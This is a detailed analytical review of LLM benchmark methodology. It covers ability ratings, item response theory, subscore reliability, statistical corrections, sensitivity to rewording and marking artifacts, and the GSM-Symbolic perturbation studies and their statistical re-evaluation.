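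Each item gets a rating from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recognising relevant information, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. The developers added a separate figure for how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, using written rubrics that explain every level with examples. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

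To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the items at each level and discard those with a higher rating on any other scale. For example, this keeps a hard reading passage from making a model look bad at science. They then fit a curve of success against level and define the model's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Its average accuracy on the natural-science items is 62%, but that average depends on how many of the items are hard. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level-5 items, the average would drop below 40% while the ability stayed at 4.3.

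The ratings show that many benchmarks don't test only what their names suggest. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also requires considerable knowledge and comprehension. Tests that do focus on reasoning can differ enormously in how much they require. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one. Whether a model's high score coexists with weak reasoning therefore depends on how much reasoning the task requires.

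Among the 15 models tested, knowledge abilities depended mostly on model size. Training to reason at length raised logical and quantitative abilities, as expected. It also raised the abilities to recognise relevant information and to work out what other people believe or want, though the latter result is based on only about 300 items.

To test whether the ratings relate to what models get right, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each model to estimate its chance of success on an item from the item's ratings. They evaluated the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Predicting from a model's overall score gives every item the same estimate, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than random guessing.

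The predictor based on ratings averaged 0.84 on tasks it had seen during training, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84) but fell to 0.79 on new ones. It took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model tested, compared with four seconds for the predictor.

Microsoft describes the result as "approximately 88% accuracy" on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o, which looks like a misreading. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, and an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions were right. The ratings still provide a good deal of information that the overall score lacks.

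### Finding the abilities in the answers

ADeLe starts with a list of abilities that people wrote. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, instead looks for abilities in the pattern of right and wrong answers. It uses item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing.

In its standard form, the theory gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a correct answer is

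P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The discrimination determines how sharply that chance rises as ability increases, so an item with a discrimination near zero barely separates better models from worse ones. In the multidimensional version, every model has several abilities and every item has a separate discrimination for each. An item that mostly tests safety will then have a high discrimination for one ability and a low one for another. A computer estimates all these numbers together from the table of answers.

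Ai2 analyzed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. Without using these labels, the analysis found two main abilities that corresponded to the two groups. Some benchmarks did not fit their labels, however. BBQ, a test of social stereotyping that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. Its questions involve keeping track of who did what, and a model can give a biased answer simply because it confused the people in the question.

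BenchMIRT predicted with 79% accuracy whether a model would answer a held-out question correctly, compared with 70% for the usual assumption that a model does about as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. However, BenchMIRT's predictions used other models' answers to the same question, whereas ADeLe's ratings can be applied to a question that no model has answered.

The abilities the method finds depend on which benchmarks are included. Ten of the 16 benchmarks measured safety, so a safety dimension was likely to appear. The method did not separate recall from reasoning, although MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH require them in different proportions. All the models had been released by March 2025.

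### The case for a single score

That lack of separation counts in favour of the overall score, as does Zhu's finding that one underlying dimension accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores. If recall and reasoning rise and fall together across models, a total over many items measures their common level more precisely than a small subset can. In Ai2's results, for example, a benchmark's plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on randomly held-out items.

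Researchers disagree about how many dimensions of ability there are. The ADeLe Team, in an essay recommending its own method, cites earlier studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the differences to the choice of models and benchmarks. Its main objection, a good one, is that such studies can only find abilities on which models differ. If every model in the sample is equally bad at something, scores don't vary with that ability, so the study can't identify it as a dimension.

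The second part of the defence comes from test theory. Schools and licensing boards have long been asked to report a separate score for each section of an exam, but these subscores are often too noisy to be useful. In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed reporting a subscore only if it estimates the test-taker's true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the score they would get on an unlimited supply of items of that kind.

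Both sides of the comparison can be put as a share of the variation in true subscores. For the observed subscore, this share is its reliability, meaning the part of its variance that isn't noise. For the total, it is r² times the total's reliability, where r is the correlation between true subscores and true totals. The criterion is therefore

reliability of subscore > r² × reliability of total.

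Suppose a 1,000-item test has 50 reasoning items, models average about 80%, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, both overall and on reasoning. With 50 items the squared standard error is 32, so the subscore's reliability is 64 / (64 + 32) = 0.67. The total's reliability is 0.98. If r is 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.88, which is higher than 0.67, so the total is the better guide to a model's reasoning. The subscore would be better only if r were below 0.83. With 500 reasoning items, the subscore's reliability would be 0.95, and it would clearly be the better guide.

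Separate knowledge and reasoning scores are harder to justify for the medical benchmarks of Thapa and colleagues than it may seem, because the two scores have a correlation of 0.98 across the 17 models in their two main comparisons. But with 4,138 reasoning questions, the reasoning subscore has a reliability of 0.993, according to a rough calculation from the published scores. The corresponding figure for predicting true reasoning scores from the total is 0.984, so the subscore narrowly meets the criterion. Estimates of a model's true reasoning score would typically be off by 1.2 points using the total and 0.8 using the subscore. With fewer than about 1,750 reasoning questions, the total would have given the better estimate.

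Instruction-following looks more separate from general reasoning. In Ai2's analysis, IFEval scores had a correlation of 0.72 with general reasoning, which leaves nearly half of their variation unexplained. Noise can't easily account for that, because IFEval's standard error is about 2 points, and noise would make up half the variance only if the 100 models' scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points. A test of instruction-following is therefore a better measure of whether a model follows instructions than a reasoning score is.

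Haberman's criterion measures whether a subscore helps tell test-takers apart, so it can miss a weakness that all models share. The estimate of a subscore from the total score includes a constant fitted to models whose subscores are already known. If every model scored exactly 13 points lower on reasoning than on knowledge, the total would predict the reasoning score perfectly and the subscore would fail the test. A hospital would still want to know about the 13-point gap, so someone has to publish the breakdown at least once.

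A criterion that averages over models can also miss unusual models. In *MediQAl*, Qwen2.5-72B and a version of Llama-70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were nearly tied on single-answer questions, at 45.9% and 47.3%, but Qwen was 2.5 points ahead on understanding and 7.3 points behind on reasoning. This is a milder version of the difference between models X and Y in the arithmetic above. A clinic choosing between them on the overall score would have missed the gap in reasoning, which probably mattered most.

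### Picking the worst group afterwards

That pair could be a chance finding. *MediQAl* reports 15 models, which form 105 pairs, and a search through that many will probably find a near-tie in overall score with a large gap on one kind of question. The usual safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With 105 comparisons and the conventional 5% risk, a gap has to be about 3.5 standard errors wide instead of 2. The overall and group scores imply that the test had about 1,700 reasoning questions, so the 7.3-point gap is about 4.3 standard errors wide and passes the stricter threshold.

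Sprague and colleagues used the same correction when they tested whether step-by-step answers helped 14 models on 13 datasets outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, a total of 182 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about nine tests would have come out positive by chance even if the method never helped, so they lowered the threshold to 0.00027. Fifty-nine results remained significant, including 26 on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where mathematical questions accounted for most of the gain.

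The search goes wrong most easily in small groups of questions. *MediQAl* covers 41 medical subjects, and the lowest accuracy that Bazoge mentions for the single-answer questions is 16.67%, in cytology. He attributes it to the small number of examples, and one right answer out of six would produce that figure. A model that is right 60% of the time gets one or none out of six about 4% of the time. If all 41 subjects had only six questions, such a model would have an over 80% chance of scoring this low in at least one of them.

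The Bonferroni correction makes it less likely that a tester will report a weakness that doesn't exist, but it doesn't correct estimates of how large a weakness is. The lowest of many category scores is usually below the model's true accuracy in that category, even when the category really is the hardest. To avoid this bias, the tester can use half of the items in each category to find the worst category and the other half to measure it. The model in the last section had a true accuracy of 80% in each of 20 categories of 50 items. Its worst category in the first half would average about 65%, and the same category would average 80% in the second half. Using half the items makes the standard error 1.4 times as large, which is another reason to decide on the categories before looking at the scores.

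## Tests that reword the question

Testers normally collect answers to only one wording of each question, so sorting old answers by kind of question can't show how a model would have handled another wording. To find out, the tester writes several alternative wordings of each question, usually with a language model's help, and discards any that change the meaning. For example, "What is the capital of France?" might become "Which city is France's capital?" In a new set of runs, the model answers every version under the same instructions and settings, and the tester marks every answer by the same rule, so any change in the mark should come from the wording.

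A model can also lose marks on a reworded question because the rewording left out a number the problem needs, or because the marking rule didn't allow for the form of a correct answer. Much of the disagreement about these tests is over how often these errors occur.

The early studies mostly changed the format or the instructions around a question. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that trivial format changes could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, a figure that later papers such as *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cite. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) reported large differences in results between paraphrased instructions and called for testing with several prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaw or Artifact?* that labelling answer options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge,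 a set of school science questions.

### How many items depend on the wording

More recent tests reword the question itself. Faghih and colleagues developed the accessibility profile for the most informative of these tests. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each item by changing the sentence structure or adopting a tone such as formal or casual. They discarded near copies and kept a rewording only if other models judged that it had the same meaning as the original. People then compared 1,072 of the remaining rewordings, from three of the benchmarks, with their originals, and their judgments matched this filter on 97% to 98% of them.

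Between 18 and 21 models answered each of six benchmarks, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per item. SimpleQA contains hard factual questions, TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions, MATH-500 is a selection of problems from MATH, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. The table gives the median over models, calculated separately for each column.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Right under every wording | Right under at least one | Outcome depends on wording |
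|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

The SimpleQA figure is low only because most models got nearly every question wrong, however it was worded. On GSM8K, a typical model scored 94% but solved only 78% of the problems correctly in all their wordings.

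For the median model, 15% of TruthfulQA items and 11% of MMLU items had the opposite result on the original wording from the result on most other wordings. These mismatches went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the total score. But anyone who studies a model's errors one at a time would draw the wrong lesson from those items.

Faulty rewordings account for some of this. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the filter on 2.3% of the pairs they checked. If the bad rewordings were spread evenly, an item with six rewordings would have about a 13% chance of including at least one that a person would reject. Not every rejected wording would change the answer, but 13% is uncomfortably close to the 20% of GSM8K items whose outcome varied. The same calculation for TruthfulQA gives about 15%, far below the 55% of items whose outcome varied, so most of the variation there must have another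 source.

### Rewording compared with asking again

Chance could explain why a model's answers change when a question is reworded, since a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Faghih and colleagues checked this with four models on about 400 items from three benchmarks. Each model answered each of seven wordings of every item five times, with its usual randomness on. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it was more common for one answer to be right and another wrong when the wordings differed than when they were the same. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, for example, this happened in 17.2% of comparisons between different wordings and 6.6% of comparisons within the same wording. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the items right, which left little room for disagreement.

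When models had five attempts at each item, using five different wordings instead of repeating one raised the chance of at least one success by 1 to 10 points, but lowered the chance of five successes by up to 11 points. Repeated runs of one prompt therefore overstate reliability for users who phrase the same request in different ways.

The main experiment switched off randomness, but a model's answers can still vary between runs. When Faghih and colleagues reran GSM8K with identical settings, the share of wordings answered correctly changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of items, depending on the model. This is another reason to discount the 20% figure. The controlled comparison is better evidence that wording itself has an effect.

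### Near-tied models

Of the 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy over all wordings differed by no more than 2 points, 53% switched rank order depending on whether a model had to succeed on just one of five wordings or on all five. Frequent switches are expected because, when two models have equal averages, the one that scores higher on one measure tends to score lower on the other.

The size of the swaps matters more, and both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs. In the largest case, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same average on MMLU, but Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points better on the strict measure, which requires success on all five wordings, and 9.3 points worse on the lenient one, which requires success on only one. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini was level on average with Qwen-3 1.7B, a very small open model, but was 9.6 points ahead on the strict measure and 6.8 points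 behind on the lenient one. A company whose software acts on each tool call without checking it would have good reason to prefer GPT-5.4-Mini, but couldn't see that from average accuracy.

Ordinary accuracy was also an unreliable way to choose between models with similar scores. In 40 of the 164 pairs of models that scored within 3 points of each other on the original wording, the more accurate model had fewer items that it solved under every wording. In 16 of those 40, the difference was larger than chance would explain.

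### A span of 74.7 points

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect. They tested eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and a set of difficult mathematics problems. Each problem had about 20 rewordings. Some changed only the style, while others retold the problem for an artist or a farmer, set it out like a computer program, or broke it into smaller questions. On average, "best-case" accuracy was 74.7 points higher than "worst-case" accuracy.

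Worst-case accuracy is the share of problems a model solved in every wording (the reliable share), and best-case accuracy is the share it solved in at least one (the latent share). The span between them is therefore the share of problems it solved in some wordings but not others. That span consists of the 45.9% it solved in the original wording but missed in another, and the 28.8% it missed in the original wording but solved in another.

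No user would see a model's worst-case or best-case score in practice. To get the worst-case score, someone would have to pick, for each problem, a wording that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each wording of each problem correctly. It would score about 95% on any set of wordings the tester chose in advance. But with 21 wordings of each problem, its worst-case score would be about 34% and its best-case score almost 100%, a span of 66 points.

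The same study also counted how many problems changed outcome when reworded, which is closer to what a user would notice. With about 13 rewordings per problem, 67.2% of problems changed outcome at least once. A single rewording chosen at random changed the outcome on only 30% of those problems, or about 20% of all problems, for better or worse.

Even 20% may be too high, because no person checked the rewordings or the marking. One of the paper's examples is a problem about the total thickness of four books. The reworded version, which the paper abridges, asks how thick the third book is and how thick all four are together, but gives none of the measurements. The model Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information and was marked wrong. If the full version also leaves out the measurements, Phi-4 was right.

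The test setup may also have affected the results. Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% on the original GSM8K problems, but 93.2% in *Same Question, Different Answers*. The size of the gap suggests that a length limit or some other setting greatly lowered the first score. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, check and mark the rewordings, the share of problems lost fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%, although the models' ranking by fragility hardly changed.

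They also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lost far more correct answers to rewording than they gained. That imbalance is largely due to high starting scores, since a model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points but can lose 95. On GSM8K, the strongest model, GPT-OSS-20B, kept 40% of its correct answers through every rewording, while Mistral-7B kept 6%, so by that measure the stronger model was much more robust.

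### Steady averages and faulty rewordings

*Same Question, Different Answers*, an earlier study by the group behind the accessibility profile, covered 13 models and four benchmarks. Average accuracy on the reworded questions was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the originals, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. But for up to 23% of individual questions, the most common outcome across wordings differed from the outcome on the original.

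The 23% includes changes between a wrong answer and no answer. On the two factual benchmarks, an answer could count as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and any change among the three counted. The outcome for Qwen-3 1.7B changed on 22% of SimpleQA items, but the model answered only about 1% of them correctly, so nearly all of its changes must have been between incorrect and not attempted. On GSM8K, the outcome changed on 18% of items for the smallest Qwen3 model and 3% for GPT-4.1.

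The study also shows how much the results depend on the quality of the rewordings. Its original filter relied on one model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each rewording kept the original meaning, and people disagreed with the filter on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they checked. Requiring GPT-5 to agree as well reduced this to about 2.3%. The share of items with a changed outcome then fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-Mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B. Poor rewordings therefore explained a third to a half of the apparent instability in the strongest models, but little of it in the weaker Llama-3 8B, which really was unstable.

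The group's two papers show a similar change. Rewording lowered the average GSM8K score of six Qwen3 models by 5.4 points in the earlier paper and by 2.1 points in the later one, which used the stricter kind of filter. Faulty rewordings probably explain much of the difference, although the two tests didn't use identical sets of items.

A reworded question can keep its meaning and still be harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared scores on original and reworded items to find models that had memorized a benchmark. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, even models with no known exposure to the test scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items. HellaSwag's wrong endings are written to be tempting, and rewriting them had made the choice harder for every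 model. Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting the drop shown by a model with no known exposure. Most studies of rewording have no such baseline, so they can't separate the effect of unfamiliar wording on the average score from the effect of added difficulty.

### Sensitivity that comes from the marking

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored rather than from the models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions, leaving the questions unchanged. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual scoring program takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, instead of using a written reply. For written answers, the program typically searches for a fixed pattern or counts matching words. Counting words gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference answer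 is "50 years".

With the usual marking, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared them with the reference, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the marking program already recognized equivalent expressions, marking by a model made almost no difference, as one would expect if crude marking were the problem.

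Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found the same fault in their own scoring. They gave small open models five versions of each prompt, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. With that version, the average accuracy of five models on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, which is worse than guessing. The scoring program looked for the answer at the start of the reply, where it found words such as "The" or "Let". When a program searched the same replies for the final answer, average accuracy was 75.5%. The same fault may affect their other results. The accuracy of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 varied by 57 points on ARC-Challenge even without the step-by-step version, but that model tends to reason before it answers. The test limited its replies to 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, so some may have ended before the answer.

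The wording of the answer options can affect scores too. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on English documents and another on Spanish translations of them, so the training data contained the same facts. The English model scored 5.3 points higher on a set of easy science questions when answers were judged by the probabilities the models assigned to the options, but the two were level when they had to write the answers themselves. Replacing each correct option with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability raised accuracy by about 8 points without changing the model's knowledge.

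These results discredit the most dramatic figures, such as swings of 65 points on a science test, but they don't show that wording is harmless. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions. The verdict was the same under all 12 versions of the instructions for 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But the verdict changed under at least one version for the other 27%, and on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the share was 48%. People marked these answers, so rigid marking can't be the cause. The average score can stay within a point while a quarter of the verdicts change, because the gains and losses cancel out.

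Models that mark answers can also be sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models chose the better of two responses to each of 10 questions. When their instructions were reworded, one model kept the same preference on only 8 questions and the other on only 7. That is a tiny sample, and choosing between two responses is harder than checking an answer against a reference. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical accuracies from two different marking models.

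### Which results survive the objection

The objection is strongest when a change in the prompt also changes the form of the answer. Faghih and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and reworded only the question, so a model was less likely to change the form of its answer. For open questions, they used several marking models and kept only the wordings on which the markers agreed. For mathematics, they used a program that recognizes equivalent expressions. The objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to their findings on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500, or to those on BFCL, where a program checked the structure of each tool call. The marking in *Same Question, Different Answers* is similarly safe, and the paper's weak point is its looser filter. Thakur and colleagues avoided rigid marking by using a model, but no person checked the marks or the rewordings.

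MMLU is the doubtful case, because Faghih and colleagues scored it by extracting the chosen option from each reply. One of their most striking results depends on these scores. When they turned on reasoning mode in Qwen3 models of six sizes, average accuracy on MMLU fell by only 3.0 points, but the share of items solved under every wording fell by 10.9 points. The small change in the average hid changes in both directions, with 25% of items becoming easier to get right across wordings and 32% becoming harder. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost 23.2 points on the stricter measure.

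On the other four benchmarks where they tried it, thinking raised the share of items solved under every wording by 4 to 12 points. It would be odd for extra reasoning to make models more dependable at mathematics and tool use but much less dependable on multiple-choice questions. A grading program that sometimes failed to find the answer in a long reply would produce this pattern. It would mark correct answers wrong for a few wordings of many items, but most items would still have at least one success. Consistent with this, the share of MMLU items solved under at least one wording rose slightly. Alternatively, thinking might make a model's choices more erratic on this kind of question. Grading the same replies again by another method, as Karmakar and Chatterjee did, would help decide between the two explanations.

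### Rankings

Rewording rarely changes the broad order of models. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five others. Most models scored lower on the rewordings, and a given model changed its answer to 15% to 30% of questions depending on the wording. Yet on every benchmark, the model rankings from the original and reworded questions had a correlation above 0.9 by Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of models change order.

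Xiao and Cheng found even less movement among 47 public models, none of which moved more than three places. Their method could have detected larger shifts, since a model they knew had trained on GSM8K's test items fell 17 places on that benchmark when the questions were reworded.

Rankings are more easily kept stable when the models differ widely. The models Lunardi and colleagues studied had average scores from 24% to 87%, and a change of a few points can't reorder models that far apart. Janeiro and colleagues cite a contrary result from Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark, in which rewording lowered the scores of leading models by up to 12% and changed the ranking in most comparisons. A buyer choosing between two models a point or two apart is in a situation more like the Brittlebench comparisons, so a high correlation across dozens of models offers little reassurance.

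### The models tested

Apart from Brittlebench, this evidence comes mostly from small open models and from OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1. The newest model that Faghih and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4-Mini, and their main comparison had thinking switched off. Sensitivity to wording seems to decline as models improve. On average, moving to a larger model in the same family raised the share of GSM8K problems solved under every wording from 68% to 81%, while ordinary accuracy rose only from 88% to 95%. Among the larger models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones were also more consistent across wordings.

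A leading model of late 2026 would probably score only slightly lower on school mathematics problems if they were reworded. Rewording problems that such a model solves only some of the time would be more informative, because wording mattered most in the October study on TruthfulQA and MMLU, where the typical model scored well below full marks.

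## Tests that change the problem but not the method of solving it

A stricter test than rewording changes the problem but keeps the method of solving it. It might replace lettuce with onions, change the prices, or add a sentence that doesn't affect the answer. A person who can solve the original should solve the new version about as often. If a model does worse on the new version, the argument is that it was probably relying on memory of the original or on surface cues rather than reasoning.

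The argument holds only if the new version is as hard as the old one. Replacing 6 × 7 with 86 × 97 keeps the method but makes the calculation harder. The new version must also still have one reasonable answer, and the drop in score must be too large to be chance. Finally, the errors must be errors of reasoning, which isn't the case when a model multiplies incorrectly after setting up the problem correctly.

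As with rewording, a drop has to be compared with how much a model's answers change when the same prompt is repeated. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5 logic problems about which object is in front of which. GPT-5's answers were about 95% consistent when the prompt was repeated, and about 82% consistent when every premise was turned around, so that "A is in front of B" became "B is behind A". Turning the premises around therefore accounts for about 13 of the 18 points of inconsistency, and chance for the other 5.

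Examining only the problems a model originally solved can also create an apparent drop in accuracy. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) changes the numbers in such problems, and *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts a "flip" whenever a model gets the original right and the variant wrong. The erratic model described earlier, which has an 80% chance of getting any item right, would miss a fifth of the variants of problems it had solved, even though the variants were no harder for it. A fair count also includes problems where the model gets the original wrong and the variant right.

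### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks, and set rules for filling the blanks, such as that the answer must be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each template, giving 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples at the start of every prompt.

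They also made versions with extra conditions. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes, which comes to $31. A harder version adds a further price cut after 25 minutes, making the answer $24, and the hardest also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, making it $18. Another set adds a clause that looks relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

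The table shows accuracy for five of the models, averaged over 50 sets except in the first column. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
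| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and could not reason formally. The results from adding conditions are the weakest evidence for this. Added conditions make a problem longer and harder, so we should expect lower scores, and o1-preview's score hardly fell.

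They also pointed to the gap of more than 12 points between Gemma-2-9B's best and worst scores, although only names and numbers differed between sets. That gap is unremarkable for 50 sets with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, because the best and worst of 50 are usually four or five standard deviations apart. The standard deviation is more informative, because it shows roughly how often two versions of the same problem get different marks. If a model solves a random version of a template with probability p, two versions get different marks with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of a set's score is the average of p(1 − p) divided by 100. The standard deviations therefore imply that two versions got different marks about 18% of the time for Gemma-2-9B and 7% for GPT-4o.

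In a later appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone would solve every version of a simple problem if they truly understood it, and none if they didn't. That is a reasonable standard for problems this easy, and Gemma-2-9B clearly didn't meet it. But this failure doesn't show whether the model's mistakes were in reasoning or arithmetic.

### The re-evaluation

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average score on the 50 new sets differed from the score on the original 100 problems, and treated the original score as exact. For Phi-3-mini, the gap was 4.3 points and the standard error of the average was about 0.4, so the evidence for a real difference looked overwhelming. But the original problems are in effect one more set from the same templates, so their score is also subject to chance. Scores on single sets had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which makes the gap only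 about 1.5 standard deviations. Ivanova and colleagues objected to the test in 2025 on similar grounds. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the test again on 20 of the open models and analysed the answers with a mixed model. This is a regression that combines effects common to all the data with effects particular to each group. Here the groups are the templates:

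log odds of a correct answer = a + b·V + u

V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, so b measures the effect of being a variant. The random effect, u, takes a different value for each template and accounts for some problems being hard in every version. Without it, the analysis would treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 unrelated problems and overstate the evidence. Długosz and colleagues refitted the regression 2,000 times, each time on a random resample of the templates, to see how much b depended on the choice of problems.

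Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant drop, and only phi-2's drop was still significant after correction for 20 comparisons. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. Its odds of answering a variant correctly were 0.23 times its odds on the original, so if it had an 80% chance of solving the original problem, it had a 48% chance of solving the variant.

The largest drop in the original 2024 table is for Gemma-7B, which scored 50% on the original problems and 25.6% on the variants. Długosz and colleagues found almost no drop, measuring 48.0% and 47.7%. The 2024 table gives exactly the same variant score and standard deviation for a second version of Gemma-7B with further training, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

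A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, though. In the new results, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 templates, a drop of that size is hard to detect in any one model, and the smallest significant drop was 6.9 points. The models all answered the same problems, so their results aren't independent, but a small general drop is still more plausible than none.

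Larger numbers in the variants may explain part of the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this and judged the change too small to matter. Długosz and colleagues found that the share of numbers below a given size differed by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets. To account for number size, they added to the regression the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem, which roughly counts digits. The drop was then no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models.

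The larger numbers are a flaw in the comparison and probably explain part of the drop in those four models, but they may not explain all of it. On the log-odds scale, the estimated effect shrank by about half for Phi-3.5-mini but by only a fifth for gemma-2b, which was already close to the threshold.

Długosz and colleagues also changed the eight worked examples in the prompt. One format reworded the solutions, another listed what was given and what to find, and two asked for a short Python program. For five of the eight models, the drop in score from the original problems to the variants was no longer significant under any of the four formats. This result is convincing for gemma-2-9b, which scored 72.0% on the originals and 71.2% on the variants when the examples listed what was given and what to find, both higher than before. It is weak evidence for Llama-3-8B, which left many answers empty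 and got at most 21% of the originals right under the two text formats.

The re-evaluation covers only small open models, none above 27 billion parameters, and tests only changes to names and numbers. It does not re-examine the effect of irrelevant clauses, which lowered scores by 15 to 63 points in the table above, far too much for any of these statistical objections to explain.

### Irrelevant information

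Some of the clauses meant to be irrelevant could reasonably be read as relevant. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves" and 2 muffins. Both o1 models left the donated items out of the comparison, as a person might if they assumed the condition was there for a reason. Other errors can't be explained this way. For example, o1-preview calculated a shopping bill at last year's prices when the problem gave today's prices and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year.

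In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant but plausible sentences to the same 100 problems. The second column below gives the most weight to the most heavily altered versions.

| Model | Unchanged problems | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% |
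| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% |

The additions barely affected the scores of the two strongest models, both from 2025. GPT-4o-mini, the only model in both studies, did better here than the 54.1% it scored in 2024, so Golsefid's sentences may be less distracting than the 2024 study's remark about small kiwis. Oddly, the score of the weakest model, Phi-4-mini, did not fall.

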